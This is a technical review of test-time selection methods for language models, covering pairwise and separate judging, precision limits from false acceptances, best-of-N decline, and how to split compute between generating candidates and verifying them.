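A win against a strong program counts for more than a win against a weak one, which matters when programs face different opponents. On 500 pairs of programs, the judge was right 86% of the time when it compared the two and 59% when it judged them separately.

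Comparing candidates lost most of its advantage over judging them separately when the separate judge's repeated verdicts were put to a vote. On the 64 hardest problems, a random candidate was correct 11% of the time. Ranking the original candidates by 40 comparisons raised this to 23%, while voting over 14 separate verdicts on each raised it to 26% but took seven times as many judge calls.

The full system solved half of these problems, but it also had the model rewrite its programs in response to the judge's criticisms. A rival system that revised its programs and then judged each one eight separate times solved 41%. The two systems' revised programs were almost equally good (36% and 33% correct on average), so most of the nine-point gap probably comes from selection. Results outside programming were mixed. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions,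 repeated rounds of comparison and revision lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 54.3%, with the largest drops in the humanities and similar subjects.

### Asking different questions instead of repeating one

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested whether repeating a comparison is the best use of extra judge calls. They ran knockout tournaments among eight candidate solutions. In one version, the judge decided which solution was better overall, either once or five times per match. In another, five judges each looked at a different aspect, such as edge cases or relevant knowledge. They ran every comparison with the two solutions in both orders. The judges were smaller than the models that generated the solutions.

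| Generator and test | Self-consistency | General question, once | General question, five times | Five aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | 96.7% | 94.7% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 50.5% | 47.3% | 49.5% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HLE | 48.0% | 42.7% | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2, AIME | 66.0% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 26.9% | 28.0% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
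| GPT-5.2, HLE | 12.0% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 15.0% |

Asking the general question five times added 0.7 to 3.2 points. Asking about five aspects, with the same number of judge calls, added another 2.7 to 13.3 points. With Gemini's candidates, a tournament on the general question did worse than self-consistency on all of these tests, even with five votes per match. Pairwise comparison therefore does not guarantee better selection, particularly when the generator is strong and the judge is weaker.

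*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared records of AI agents working on computer tasks. Raising the number of repeated evaluations from 1 to 16 improved accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, while each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%.

That study also reports better selection than the Swiss tournament with fewer comparisons. In its method, which *Mid-Harness* (2026) also uses, the candidates are arranged in a ring and the judge compares each with its neighbours. The best performers become pivots, and the judge then compares every candidate with them. With 20 candidates and four pivots, this takes fewer than 90 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

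Rerunning the judge may do little for agents, whose work is longer and harder to check. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its own attempts at coding tasks in three independent runs. The results varied little (17.1%, 18.0% and 18.2%), so random variation in the verdicts does not explain why selection fell short.

None of these studies repeats the search by Zhao and colleagues at full size with a newer model. Shi and Jin came closest. They applied their trained judge, Heimdall, to solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 64 candidates per problem and 16 verdicts on each. Heimdall was right about 90% of the time for both models, and selection improved both models' results. But the result doesn't show that a newer model could do as well without special training.

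## How false acceptances limit the gain from more candidates

If a system picks at random among the candidates the judge accepts, its success rate on a problem levels off at the precision ceiling as it generates more candidates.

Suppose that each candidate is correct with probability p, and that the judge accepts correct candidates with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and it is accepted, correct or not, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The judge rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N. If it accepts at least one, the one that the system picks is correct with probability a/s. Iyengar therefore gives the success rate as

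(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the precision ceiling, and the second is the probability that the judge accepts at least one candidate. The formula describes a system that generates up to N candidates one at a time and submits the first that the judge accepts. It assumes that candidates for a given problem are independent, and it counts submitting nothing as a failure.

Take p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Then a is 0.27, s is 0.41 and the ceiling is 0.66.

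| Candidates | Coverage | One verdict | Majority of three | Unanimity of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

With one verdict per candidate, success is nearly at its limit by 16 candidates, although coverage is above 0.99. With a single candidate, the judge only lowers success, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other to choose.

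The number of verdicts, k, does not appear in the formula, so extra verdicts can help only by changing t and f. The last two columns assume that verdicts are independent, in which case a majority of three raises t to 0.972 and lowers f to 0.104, while requiring unanimity lowers t to 0.729 and f to 0.008. If the judge gave the same verdict on a candidate in every run, the last three columns would be identical.

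Unanimity does worst with one candidate and best with 16 because more candidates make up for false rejections but not for false acceptances. A judge that rejected half of the correct candidates but never accepted a wrong one would succeed 93% of the time with 16 candidates, and its success rate would approach 100% as more were added. Programs that check formal proofs come close to being such a judge.

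The ceiling also depends on how hard the problem is. If only one candidate in 100 is correct, the same t and f give a ceiling of 4%, even though 1,000 candidates almost certainly include a correct one. As N grows, such problems raise coverage but add little to the number of problems solved.

### Rare correct answers among many candidates

This could explain the wide gap Brown and colleagues found on MATH between coverage and the share of problems solved. All three of their selection methods levelled off at around 100 candidates. A majority vote levels off because a rare correct answer never becomes the most common one. A reward model can in principle find a single correct solution among thousands, but the one they used did not.

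The correct solutions contained evidence that a better judge could have used. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to grade-school problems that reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 such solutions had sound reasoning, and three of the other four came from a problem whose reference answer was wrong.

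In programming tasks, a system can check candidates by running tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the share solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. This gain does not show that tests remove the limit, because the same tests selected and graded the solutions, which made a false acceptance impossible by definition. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of these issues had tests that gave different results on repeated runs of the same program. On those issues, more attempts mean more chances of passing by luck.

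### When the highest score is misleading

Under best-of-N, the limit is instead the precision among the highest-scoring candidates, which can be above or below the precision among all accepted candidates. Let R_b be the share of candidates with score b or lower, and let c_b be the share of candidates with score b that are correct. Iyengar shows that, with ties broken at random, the success rate is

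Σ_b (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) · c_b,

where R_(b−1) is the share of candidates with a score below b. The expression in brackets is the probability that b is the highest score among the N candidates. As N grows, this probability approaches 1 for the highest score that the judge ever gives.

Suppose a judge gives three scores, again on a problem where 30% of candidates are correct:

| Score | Share of all candidates | Correct among them |
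|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 25% |
| Middle | 35% | 70% |
| Low | 63% | 8% |

The middle score is a good sign, but most of the rare candidates with the high score are wrong solutions that happen to suit the judge. The formula gives these success rates:

| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Adding candidates mainly raises the chance that at least one has the middle score or higher until there are eight, and after that it mainly raises the chance that one has the misleading high score. With 256 candidates, the system does worse than submitting a single candidate without a judge. Picking at random among accepted candidates can't get worse as N grows, because the formula for its performance never decreases with N.

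Cobbe and colleagues saw such a decline in 2021 when they used a discriminative verifier with 6 billion parameters to choose among solutions to grade-school problems. Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem, then began to fall. They suggested that the risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly eventually outweighed the benefit of a wider search. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and took this as a sign that the verifier relied on fairly coarse cues.

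Taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions to choose the final answer helped. With 100 candidates, voting worked best among the top three to five, and with 3,200 candidates, among about the top 30. With voting, a wrong solution with an unusually high score can determine the final answer only if other highly ranked solutions reach the same answer.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites theoretical results that the average quality of best-of-N can fail to improve as N grows, and that a method based on accepting or rejecting candidates reduces this problem.

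A high score can also be more reliable than acceptance alone. In Iyengar's analysis, choosing the candidate with the highest Weaver score beat selection by the language-model judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, so neither method is more reliable in general.

### Programs that pass incomplete tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the ceiling for generated programs. Their system generated programs until one passed a set of tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of simple Python tasks, with the original tests as the judge. A program counted as correct only if it also passed a much larger set of hidden tests.

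One task asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converts each number to an integer, which turns 2.5 into 2. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed, and running them again would not expose the error.

With unlimited attempts, the success rate on a task is the share of passing programs that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues estimated this limit for many models, mostly from 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Weaker models had lower limits, and some could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

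Much of this effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong, and the difference between weak and strong models was larger on those tasks. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and assumed that these never reject a correct program. Tests written by a language model could both accept wrong programs and reject correct ones.

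### When a wrong answer is worse than none

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In software, a hidden bug can do more damage than a missing program. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and no answer is worth 0. For a single problem, generating another candidate after a rejection is worthwhile only if

a/s > c / (1 + c).

In the first example, where the ceiling is 0.66, sampling more candidates is worthwhile if c is below about 1.9. If c is higher, it is better not to answer. Since a/s does not change with N, if computation is free, the best choice for a known problem is either unlimited attempts or none.

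A limited number of attempts becomes best when the system doesn't know which problems are hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with values based on Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model solves easy tasks, 58% of the total, with probability 0.87 per attempt, and hard tasks with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Their model implies these figures for tasks on which every earlier attempt failed the tests:

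| Attempt | Hard tasks among those remaining | Wrong programs among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

Most easy tasks succeed at the first attempt, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. The best number falls to one if the harm is twice the benefit, and to zero if it is ten times the benefit.

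Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts from up to 200 actual programs per task. When they assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. When they assumed less harm, the best number was sometimes much higher, particularly for models whose later passing programs were only slightly less reliable than their early ones. The right limit therefore depends on the application, and they did not estimate the harm from a wrong program in any real one.

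### Stronger generators and more convincing errors

A stronger generator produces fewer wrong candidates, but a judge may accept a larger share of them. Iyengar measured this on HumanEval with 17 models. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The models ranked in almost the same order by this rate as by accuracy, and the same pattern appeared on MBPP and CodeContests. A likely reason is that a strong model's remaining errors are often subtle, such as mishandling an unusual input that the tests leave out.

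Iyengar presents this as a replication of the result by Stroebl and colleagues, but the two studies measure different rates. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises as the generator gets stronger, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls.

Both can be true at once. Suppose that a weak generator solves 10% of tasks and a strong one 87%, and that the tests accept every correct program and the shares of wrong programs given above. Out of 1,000 programs each:

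| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all passing | 100 | 870 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 130 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 14 | 40 |
| Wrong programs among those that pass | 12% | 4% |

The strong generator's errors are about 20 times as likely to pass as the weaker generator's, but it makes so few errors that its passing programs are still more reliable.

Filtering candidates with a judge can bring a weaker generator closer to a stronger one. Zhou and colleagues generated 64 candidates per problem and measured the share of correct ones among those the judge accepted, which is close to the precision ceiling. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap between Google's Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%. The smaller model solved fewer problems, but its errors were easier to reject. When the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or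 very hard, neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B helped much as a judge, so GPT-4o had little advantage.

When judges that give scores accept more of a strong model's errors, this may only mean that the threshold is wrong. Iyengar compared two Llama 3.1 models on MATH-500, using 19 reward models with a fixed threshold for acceptance. Sixteen of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter model more often than those from the 8-billion-parameter model. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only nine of the 19 now accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, as expected by chance. The reward models had given the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

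Unlike a fixed set of tests, a yes-or-no judge that runs several times on each candidate has such a threshold to adjust, because a system can require more yes verdicts before it accepts the candidate. Iyengar did not test whether raising the threshold removes the effect for language-model judges.

### Why some searches keep improving

The ceiling applies when the system picks at random among accepted candidates. The search by Zhao and colleagues, which kept improving up to 200 candidates, instead scores each candidate by its share of yes verdicts and ranks them. As N grows, the highest score in the pool rises, so success keeps improving as long as candidates with higher scores are more likely to be correct. Their finding of implicit scaling fits this condition, since larger pools were more likely to contain a correct solution that is easy to verify.

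Repeated verdicts can also raise the limit itself, because the winner from a very large pool has only yes verdicts, as it would under a unanimity rule. In the first example, three verdicts per candidate raise the limit from 0.66 to 0.98 if the verdicts are independent.

If the judge accepts very few wrong candidates, success can keep rising as many more candidates are added, even with a random pick among those accepted. Suppose one candidate in 200 is correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 0.1% of wrong ones. The ceiling is then 82%, but success is only 7% with 16 candidates and 55% with 200. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower success by at most N · f · (1 − p), the expected number of wrong candidates that the judge accepts. With 16 candidates, that bound is 1.6 percentage points, so success is low mainly because correct candidates are rare.

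The average over a test set can keep rising after many of its problems have stopped improving, because problems reach their limits at different values of N. A pool of 200 candidates may also be too small to reveal a later decline. If one candidate in 10,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct one, a pool of 200 has a 2% chance of containing such a candidate, compared with 63% for a pool of 10,000.

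## Splitting a fixed budget between generating and verifying

Repeated verdicts can raise the limit set by false acceptances, but each one uses compute that could have generated another candidate. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared the performance of self-consistency, which uses the whole budget to generate candidates, with that of best-of-N, which uses part of it for a generative judge. They also worked out how best-of-N should divide its budget between candidates and verdicts as the budget grows.

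### What a verdict costs

A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. Suppose that a candidate takes T tokens and a verdict, including its critique, takes λT. If the same model does both jobs, N candidates with k verdicts each take 2PT · N(1 + λk) operations. The factor 2PT is the same for every way of dividing the budget, so Singhi and colleagues drop it and measure cost as

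C = N(1 + λk).

One unit is the cost of one candidate. Self-consistency has k = 0, so it costs N. If critiques are twice as long as solutions, λ is 2, and these four plans cost about the same:

| Candidates | Verdicts per candidate | Cost | Coverage if 5% of candidates are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 | 0 | 272 | more than 99.9% |
| 32 | 4 | 288 | 81% |
| 16 | 8 | 272 | 56% |
| 4 | 32 | 260 | 19% |

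The last column shows what is lost on a hard problem when verdicts use budget that could have gone to generating candidates. Self-consistency almost certainly has a correct answer among its 272 candidates, but it submits a wrong answer if that answer is more common. A judge could pick out the rare correct answer, but eight verdicts per candidate leave budget for so few candidates that there is a 44% chance none is correct. On an easier problem, where 40% of candidates are correct and no wrong answer accounts for more than 20%, a vote among 272 candidates is almost always right, which leaves a judge almost no room to improve the result. Verdicts therefore help mainly when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one, but the correct one is not so rare that a small pool misses it.

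The formula counts only written tokens, although the judge also has to read the candidate, and reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one. With λ = 2 and k = 8, reading raises the computation per candidate from 17 units to about 18 if the system processes the candidate once and reuses the result for all eight runs, or to about 25 if it processes the candidate again for each run. The formula also assumes that the generator and the judge are the same size. If the judge has a tenth as many parameters as the generator, each of its tokens takes a tenth as much computation, so critiques twice as long as solutions give an effective λ of 0.2.

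### Self-consistency against a judge at equal compute

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. A fine-tuned version of the same model then produced up to 32 verdicts on each solution. It was trained on critiques by GPT-4o, much as Zhang and colleagues trained their verifier. Each solution's score was the average probability of "Yes" across its verdicts.

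Singhi and colleagues calculated how smaller pools would do from the candidates they already had, without new runs. If M candidates are ranked by score, the candidate in place i is the highest-scoring of a random subset of N with probability C(M − i, N − 1) / C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities for the correct candidates gives the success rate of best-of-N, averaged over every possible subset.

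Comparing systems at equal numbers of candidates makes the judge look efficient because it leaves out the verdicts, which take 64 of every 65 units that the judged system uses. With 32 verdicts per candidate, best-of-N beat self-consistency at every pool size and matched it with a quarter of the candidates. But each judged candidate takes 65 units, compared with one for an unjudged candidate, so matching self-consistency with a quarter of the candidates took about 16 times as many units.

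At equal compute, self-consistency was better until the budget was large. Across the splits that Singhi and colleagues tried, the judge needed 8 times as much compute to match self-consistency and 128 times as much to beat self-consistency's best result by 3.8 points. Self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 candidates, which used 128 units of compute, while 256 candidates with 32 verdicts each used 16,640 units.

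The other models and tests gave the same pattern. The multiples compare the judged system's compute with that of self-consistency.

| Generator and test | Judge | Compute to match | Gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Trained | 8× | 3.8 points | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Trained | 16× | almost doubled | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Trained | 64× | 5.4 points | 512× |
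| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5 points | 16× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7 points | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA Diamond | Prompted | not stated | 2.5 points | 256× |

The abstract says that a judge needs "up to 8×" the compute to match self-consistency, but two of these figures are higher.

The large multiples show how much compute the extra accuracy from a judge requires. A user who has 128 times the compute still gets more from a judge than from self-consistency, because more candidates add almost nothing once self-consistency has levelled off.

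The judge helped most on hard problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, it solved up to 30% more problems than self-consistency. Relative gains look larger when the starting rate is low, however. A six-point gain is a 30% increase from 20% but only a 7.5% increase from 80%. The AIME 2024 result is stronger evidence that a judge helps with difficult problems, because this judge almost doubled the success rate despite having trained only on the easier MATH problems.

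A better judge also needs less compute. Singhi and colleagues compared a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B judge with the same model given only a prompt and two examples. The fine-tuned judge reached the same accuracy with up to 16 times less compute, even though they counted each of its verdicts as using twice as much. In most cases good results took at least 32 verdicts per candidate, which they attribute to noise in individual verdicts. If so, a judge with more reliable critiques would need fewer. The comparison leaves out the compute used for training, for which GPT-4o wrote about 120,000 critiques before filtering (four for each of four solutions to each of 7,500 problems). The training compute matters less the more problems the judge checks.

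### How the best split changes with the budget

To see how the best balance between candidates and verdicts shifts, Singhi and colleagues sampled up to 128 candidates per problem and 128 verdicts per candidate, and adapted a method for dividing a training budget between model size and data:

1. Keep N fixed and measure the share of problems solved as k doubles from 1 to 128.
2. Plot the result against the cost C, with one curve for each N.
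3. Smooth the curves and fill in the values between the measured points.
4. At each budget, find the N whose curve is highest.
5. Fit a power law, N ∝ C^a, to these best values.
6. Repeat the procedure with k fixed and N varying to get k ∝ C^b.

For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 0.57 and b was 0.39, so multiplying the budget by 16 multiplies the best number of candidates by about 4.9 (16^0.57) and the best number of verdicts by about 2.9 (16^0.39). The analysis was repeated on MATH with two other models, using up to 64 candidates and 64 verdicts for the largest model.

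| Model | a | b | Candidates at 16× the budget | Verdicts at 16× the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained judge | 0.57 | 0.39 | 4.9× | 2.9× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained judge | 0.75 | 0.32 | 8.0× | 2.4× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge | 0.69 | 0.43 | 6.8× | 3.3× |

Singhi and colleagues summarize this by saying that candidates should scale 1.5 to 2 times faster than verdicts, meaning that the exponent for candidates should be 1.5 to 2 times the exponent for verdicts. For the Qwen model, the ratio is 2.3. For all three models, both numbers should grow with the budget and candidates should grow faster, but the exponents vary enough to change a plan considerably. With 256 times the budget, an exponent of 0.57 gives 24 times as many candidates, while an exponent of 0.75 gives 64 times as many.

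The laws describe how the numbers of candidates and verdicts grow with the budget, so a user must first find a good split at one budget. Suppose a trial with the Llama model shows that 32 candidates with four verdicts each is the best use of 288 units. At 16 times the budget, or 4,608 units, the laws suggest 155 candidates with 12 verdicts each. That plan costs 3,875 units, which leaves about a sixth of the budget unspent. The plan doesn't match the budget because Singhi and colleagues fitted the two exponents separately, without requiring the total cost to equal the budget. From the same starting point, the Qwen exponents would give a plan that exceeds the budget. A simple remedy is to take the number of candidates from the law and spend the rest of the budget on verdicts, which in the Llama example allows 14 per candidate.

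Iyengar turned the Llama exponents into a fixed rule for splitting the budget. The rule scored 0.05 points below the best split in hindsight on MATH-500 and 1.2 points below it on GPQA. This tests whether the exponents transfer to other settings, not whether they were right in the original one.

### Small test sets and assumed lengths

The gains in these experiments amount to very few problems. On 128 MATH problems, 3.8 points is about five problems and 1.7 points is about two. The GPQA test had 64 questions, so 2.5 points is fewer than two, and on the 30 AIME problems it is less than one. Averaging over many subsets of candidates reduces the noise from sampling candidates, but not the noise from the choice of test problems.

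The compute multiples are even less certain than the gains. When two curves are nearly flat, a small change in the height of one can greatly change the budget at which they cross. This may partly explain why the judge needed 8 times the compute with Llama-3.1-8B and 64 times with Qwen-2.5-7B, two models of similar size on the same test. Self-consistency's win at low budgets in all six settings is better evidence than any single multiple.

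The compute ratio λ is also an assumption. Singhi and colleagues set it to 2 based on their token limits, 1,024 for a solution and 2,048 for a trained judge's critique, rather than the lengths the model actually wrote. If critiques were on average as long as solutions, a candidate with 32 verdicts would take 33 units of compute instead of 65, and the multiples at that setting would be about half as large. GPT-4o's training critiques tended to be longer than the solutions, so a λ above 1 is plausible, but its exact value is unknown.

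The comparison also depends on having a strong alternative to the judge that takes little compute. Self-consistency provides one only where a program can match final answers. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) note in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* that even free-form mathematical answers first need a step that groups equivalent expressions, and this grouping can be ambiguous. For proofs and most programs, there is no vote to compare the judge with. The judge then has to beat only a random choice or whatever tests are available, so it can be worth using at a much smaller budget.

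### Adding a cheap score to the vote

Singhi and colleagues treated the vote and the judge as alternatives, but weighted self-consistency and Heimdall's rule combine them. Heimdall's rule penalises answers that few candidates reach. Both rules also work with the single scores of a discriminative verifier.

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* tests such hybrids on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using a verifier with only 1.5 billion parameters. The verifier's training loss compares ten solutions to the same problem and pushes each correct solution's score above each wrong one's. The verifier reads only the final write-up, because including the generator's chain of thought made its selections worse. The table gives accuracy with 32 candidates per problem.

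| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Self-consistency | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted self-consistency | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Heimdall's rule | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The verifier alone did worse than a plain vote on three of the four tests. Both hybrids beat the vote on all four, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Not counting the verifier's training, scoring 32 candidates took 2% as much compute as writing them, which is less than writing one more candidate would take.

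The hybrids gain little because the vote still largely decides the answer. With this verifier, the researchers set the weight of the penalty on rare answers, α, to 0.5, whereas Shi and Jin used 0.1 with their stronger judge. With 32 candidates and one score each, the penalty subtracts 0.87 from the score of an answer that only one candidate reaches, and 0.16 if ten candidates reach it. To beat those ten, the lone candidate needs a score 0.71 higher than their average, compared with 0.14 higher if α were 0.1. A hybrid with a weak verifier will therefore seldom select a correct answer that appears only once, whereas Zhao and colleagues' search did so with one correct solution among 200.

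The researchers also compared the hybrids with Heimdall, a generative judge with 32 billion parameters, on AIME 2025. Generating one Heimdall verdict on each of 32 candidates took about 1.5 times as much compute as writing the candidates, a ratio based on estimated operations instead of token limits. The hybrids scored 6.1 points higher than Heimdall when the budget was enough to write about eight candidates without a judge, and 2.5 points higher when it was enough for 16. Heimdall did best with two verdicts per candidate, and in that setting it scored higher than the hybrids once the budget was enough for about 35 candidates without a judge. As in the study by Singhi and colleagues, written critiques were worth the compute only after extra candidates had stopped helping much.

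The paper's largest lead, 15.3 points at a time limit of 13.8 minutes on one graphics processor, needs more caution. According to the published timings, that is how long it takes to write one candidate (273 seconds) and get two Heimdall verdicts on it (552 seconds). The hybrids therefore seem to have been compared with a system that had only one candidate, so no judge could have improved the choice. The same processor can write 16 candidates in 13 minutes because it works on many at once. With about two minutes more, enough for Heimdall to judge four candidates, the lead was only 2.8 points.

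Heimdall also has about 20 times as many parameters as the small verifier, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of writing no critique from the effect of size. It does show that combining a small verifier with a vote gives good accuracy for the compute used. A generative judge with 1.5 billion parameters would also take little compute, though it would probably be less accurate.

A generative verifier can outperform a discriminative one of the same size when there are many candidates. *SWE-Lego* (2026) compared the two kinds at 8 and 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. They performed about equally well with few candidates, but as the number grew, the discriminative verifiers levelled off while the generative ones kept improving. These comparisons used equal numbers of candidates, not equal compute, so they do not show which kind performs better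 on a fixed compute budget. The vote that made a weak discriminative verifier useful in mathematics also cannot be used for software repairs.

### Tests with newer reasoning models

Most of the models in the study by Singhi and colleagues wrote short solutions, whereas current reasoning models often check their own work before they answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found self-checking in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Adding a separate judge also helped the older families more, probably because a model that has already checked its solution leaves fewer errors for a similar check to find.

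Compute can also go into a longer first attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compared adding a verification call with raising the token limit for the original solution. Verifying only selected answers was more efficient than verifying all of them, but once every token was counted, a longer first attempt could be a better use of the budget than either form of verification. A judge should therefore have to beat a generator with a tuned token limit, as well as a vote among short solutions.

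Gupta and colleagues compared checking with voting on 100 GPQA questions, using Qwen3-14B to solve the questions and to judge the steps. Their system rewrites each solution as a series of steps, has judges check every step, and declines to answer if the solution doesn't pass. Over three runs, it answered 35% of the time, and 87.6% of those answers were right. It generated about as many tokens per question as eight ordinary solutions, so they compared it with self-consistency voting among eight solutions and declining when too few agreed. Self-consistency also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of its answers were right. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test doesn't show which method is better.

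The checking system also read about 72,000 tokens per question and wrote about 45,000. Counting both, it used as many tokens as 19 solutions. Self-consistency with 30 solutions used 1.57 times as many tokens as the checking system, answered 41% of the questions, and was right on 92.7% of those it answered. Some of the checking system's budget went to failures unrelated to judging. In a diagnostic run with a related setup, 52 of 88 completed questions never reached a judge because the model could not put the solution into the required form.

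Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured the cost of judging in money. They tested five inexpensive reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model wrote three candidates per problem, then read all three in a single call and chose one. On competition mathematics, the judge's choice was right in 186 of 292 combinations of model and problem, and a vote among the same candidates was right in 182. Each combination was run only once, so this difference could easily be chance. The vote cost 12% to 21% less.

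Judging all the candidates together takes much less compute than judging them one at a time. The savings imply that the joint call used between 0.4 and 0.8 times as much compute as generating one candidate. Three separate verdicts, each as long as a solution, would use three times as much as one candidate. A fourth candidate would therefore have used more compute than the judge did, but Yang and colleagues don't report whether a vote among four would have beaten the judge's choice among three.

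On programming problems, a free check was better than a judge. Each task came with a few public examples of inputs and correct outputs, and the models could run their programs on them. These are the results for 500 combinations of model and problem:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| Three candidates, judge chooses | 376 |
| Same, but submit an available candidate if the judge fails to choose | 437 |
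| Three candidates, submit the one that passes most public examples | 453 |

The judge did poorly mostly because some calls returned no usable choice. With a simple fallback for those calls, judging did better than a single attempt. It still did worse than counting passed examples, which cost 12% to 49% less, even though the judge had access to the same examples. Neither this study nor the one by Gupta and colleagues varied the number of verdicts per candidate, so the exponents remain untested on current reasoning models.

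Spending the budget on a stronger generator may be better than any split between a weaker generator and a judge. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 76.7% with one attempt at $0.05 per problem, and 86.7% with three candidates and a judge at $0.18. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95% with one attempt at $0.10. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, about half the rate used here, the judged system would cost slightly less than Opus but would still be less accurate. On the programming problems, one DeepSeek attempt cost less than one Opus attempt and solved 99 of 100 problems, compared with 93 for Opus.

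## Choosing the split for each setting and each problem

The best way to divide a budget depends on its size, the judge and the problems, so a rule that works in one setting can waste compute in another. Suppose a verdict takes as much compute as a candidate. A budget of 16 units is then enough for eight candidates with one verdict each, or for a single candidate with nine verdicts, which leaves no alternatives to choose from. With 1,024 units, the same plans allow 512 and 102 candidates. Coverage is high under both, so the reliability of the verdicts matters more.

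The judge matters as much. Using nine verdicts instead of one removed many false acceptances on GPQA but none on MATH-500. A user can't know in advance which case applies, so Iyengar proposes measuring it on a pilot set of problems with known answers. The method, called SPLIT, uses the pilot to choose a plan.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

SPLIT has six steps:

1. Generate several candidates for each pilot problem (32 in most of the tests), mark them as correct or wrong, and collect the judge's verdicts on them.
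2. Estimate how difficulty varies, by fitting a distribution to the success rates of the pilot problems.
3. Estimate how often the judge accepts correct and wrong candidates, and how much its repeated verdicts on one candidate agree.
4. If several generators are available, estimate how far they succeed and fail on the same problems.
5. List the possible plans. Each has a mix of generators and either a number of verdicts per candidate or a threshold for acceptance. The budget then determines how many candidates the plan can afford.
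6. Predict each plan's success from the formula for selection among accepted candidates, or from the one for best-of-N, and choose the plan with the highest prediction.

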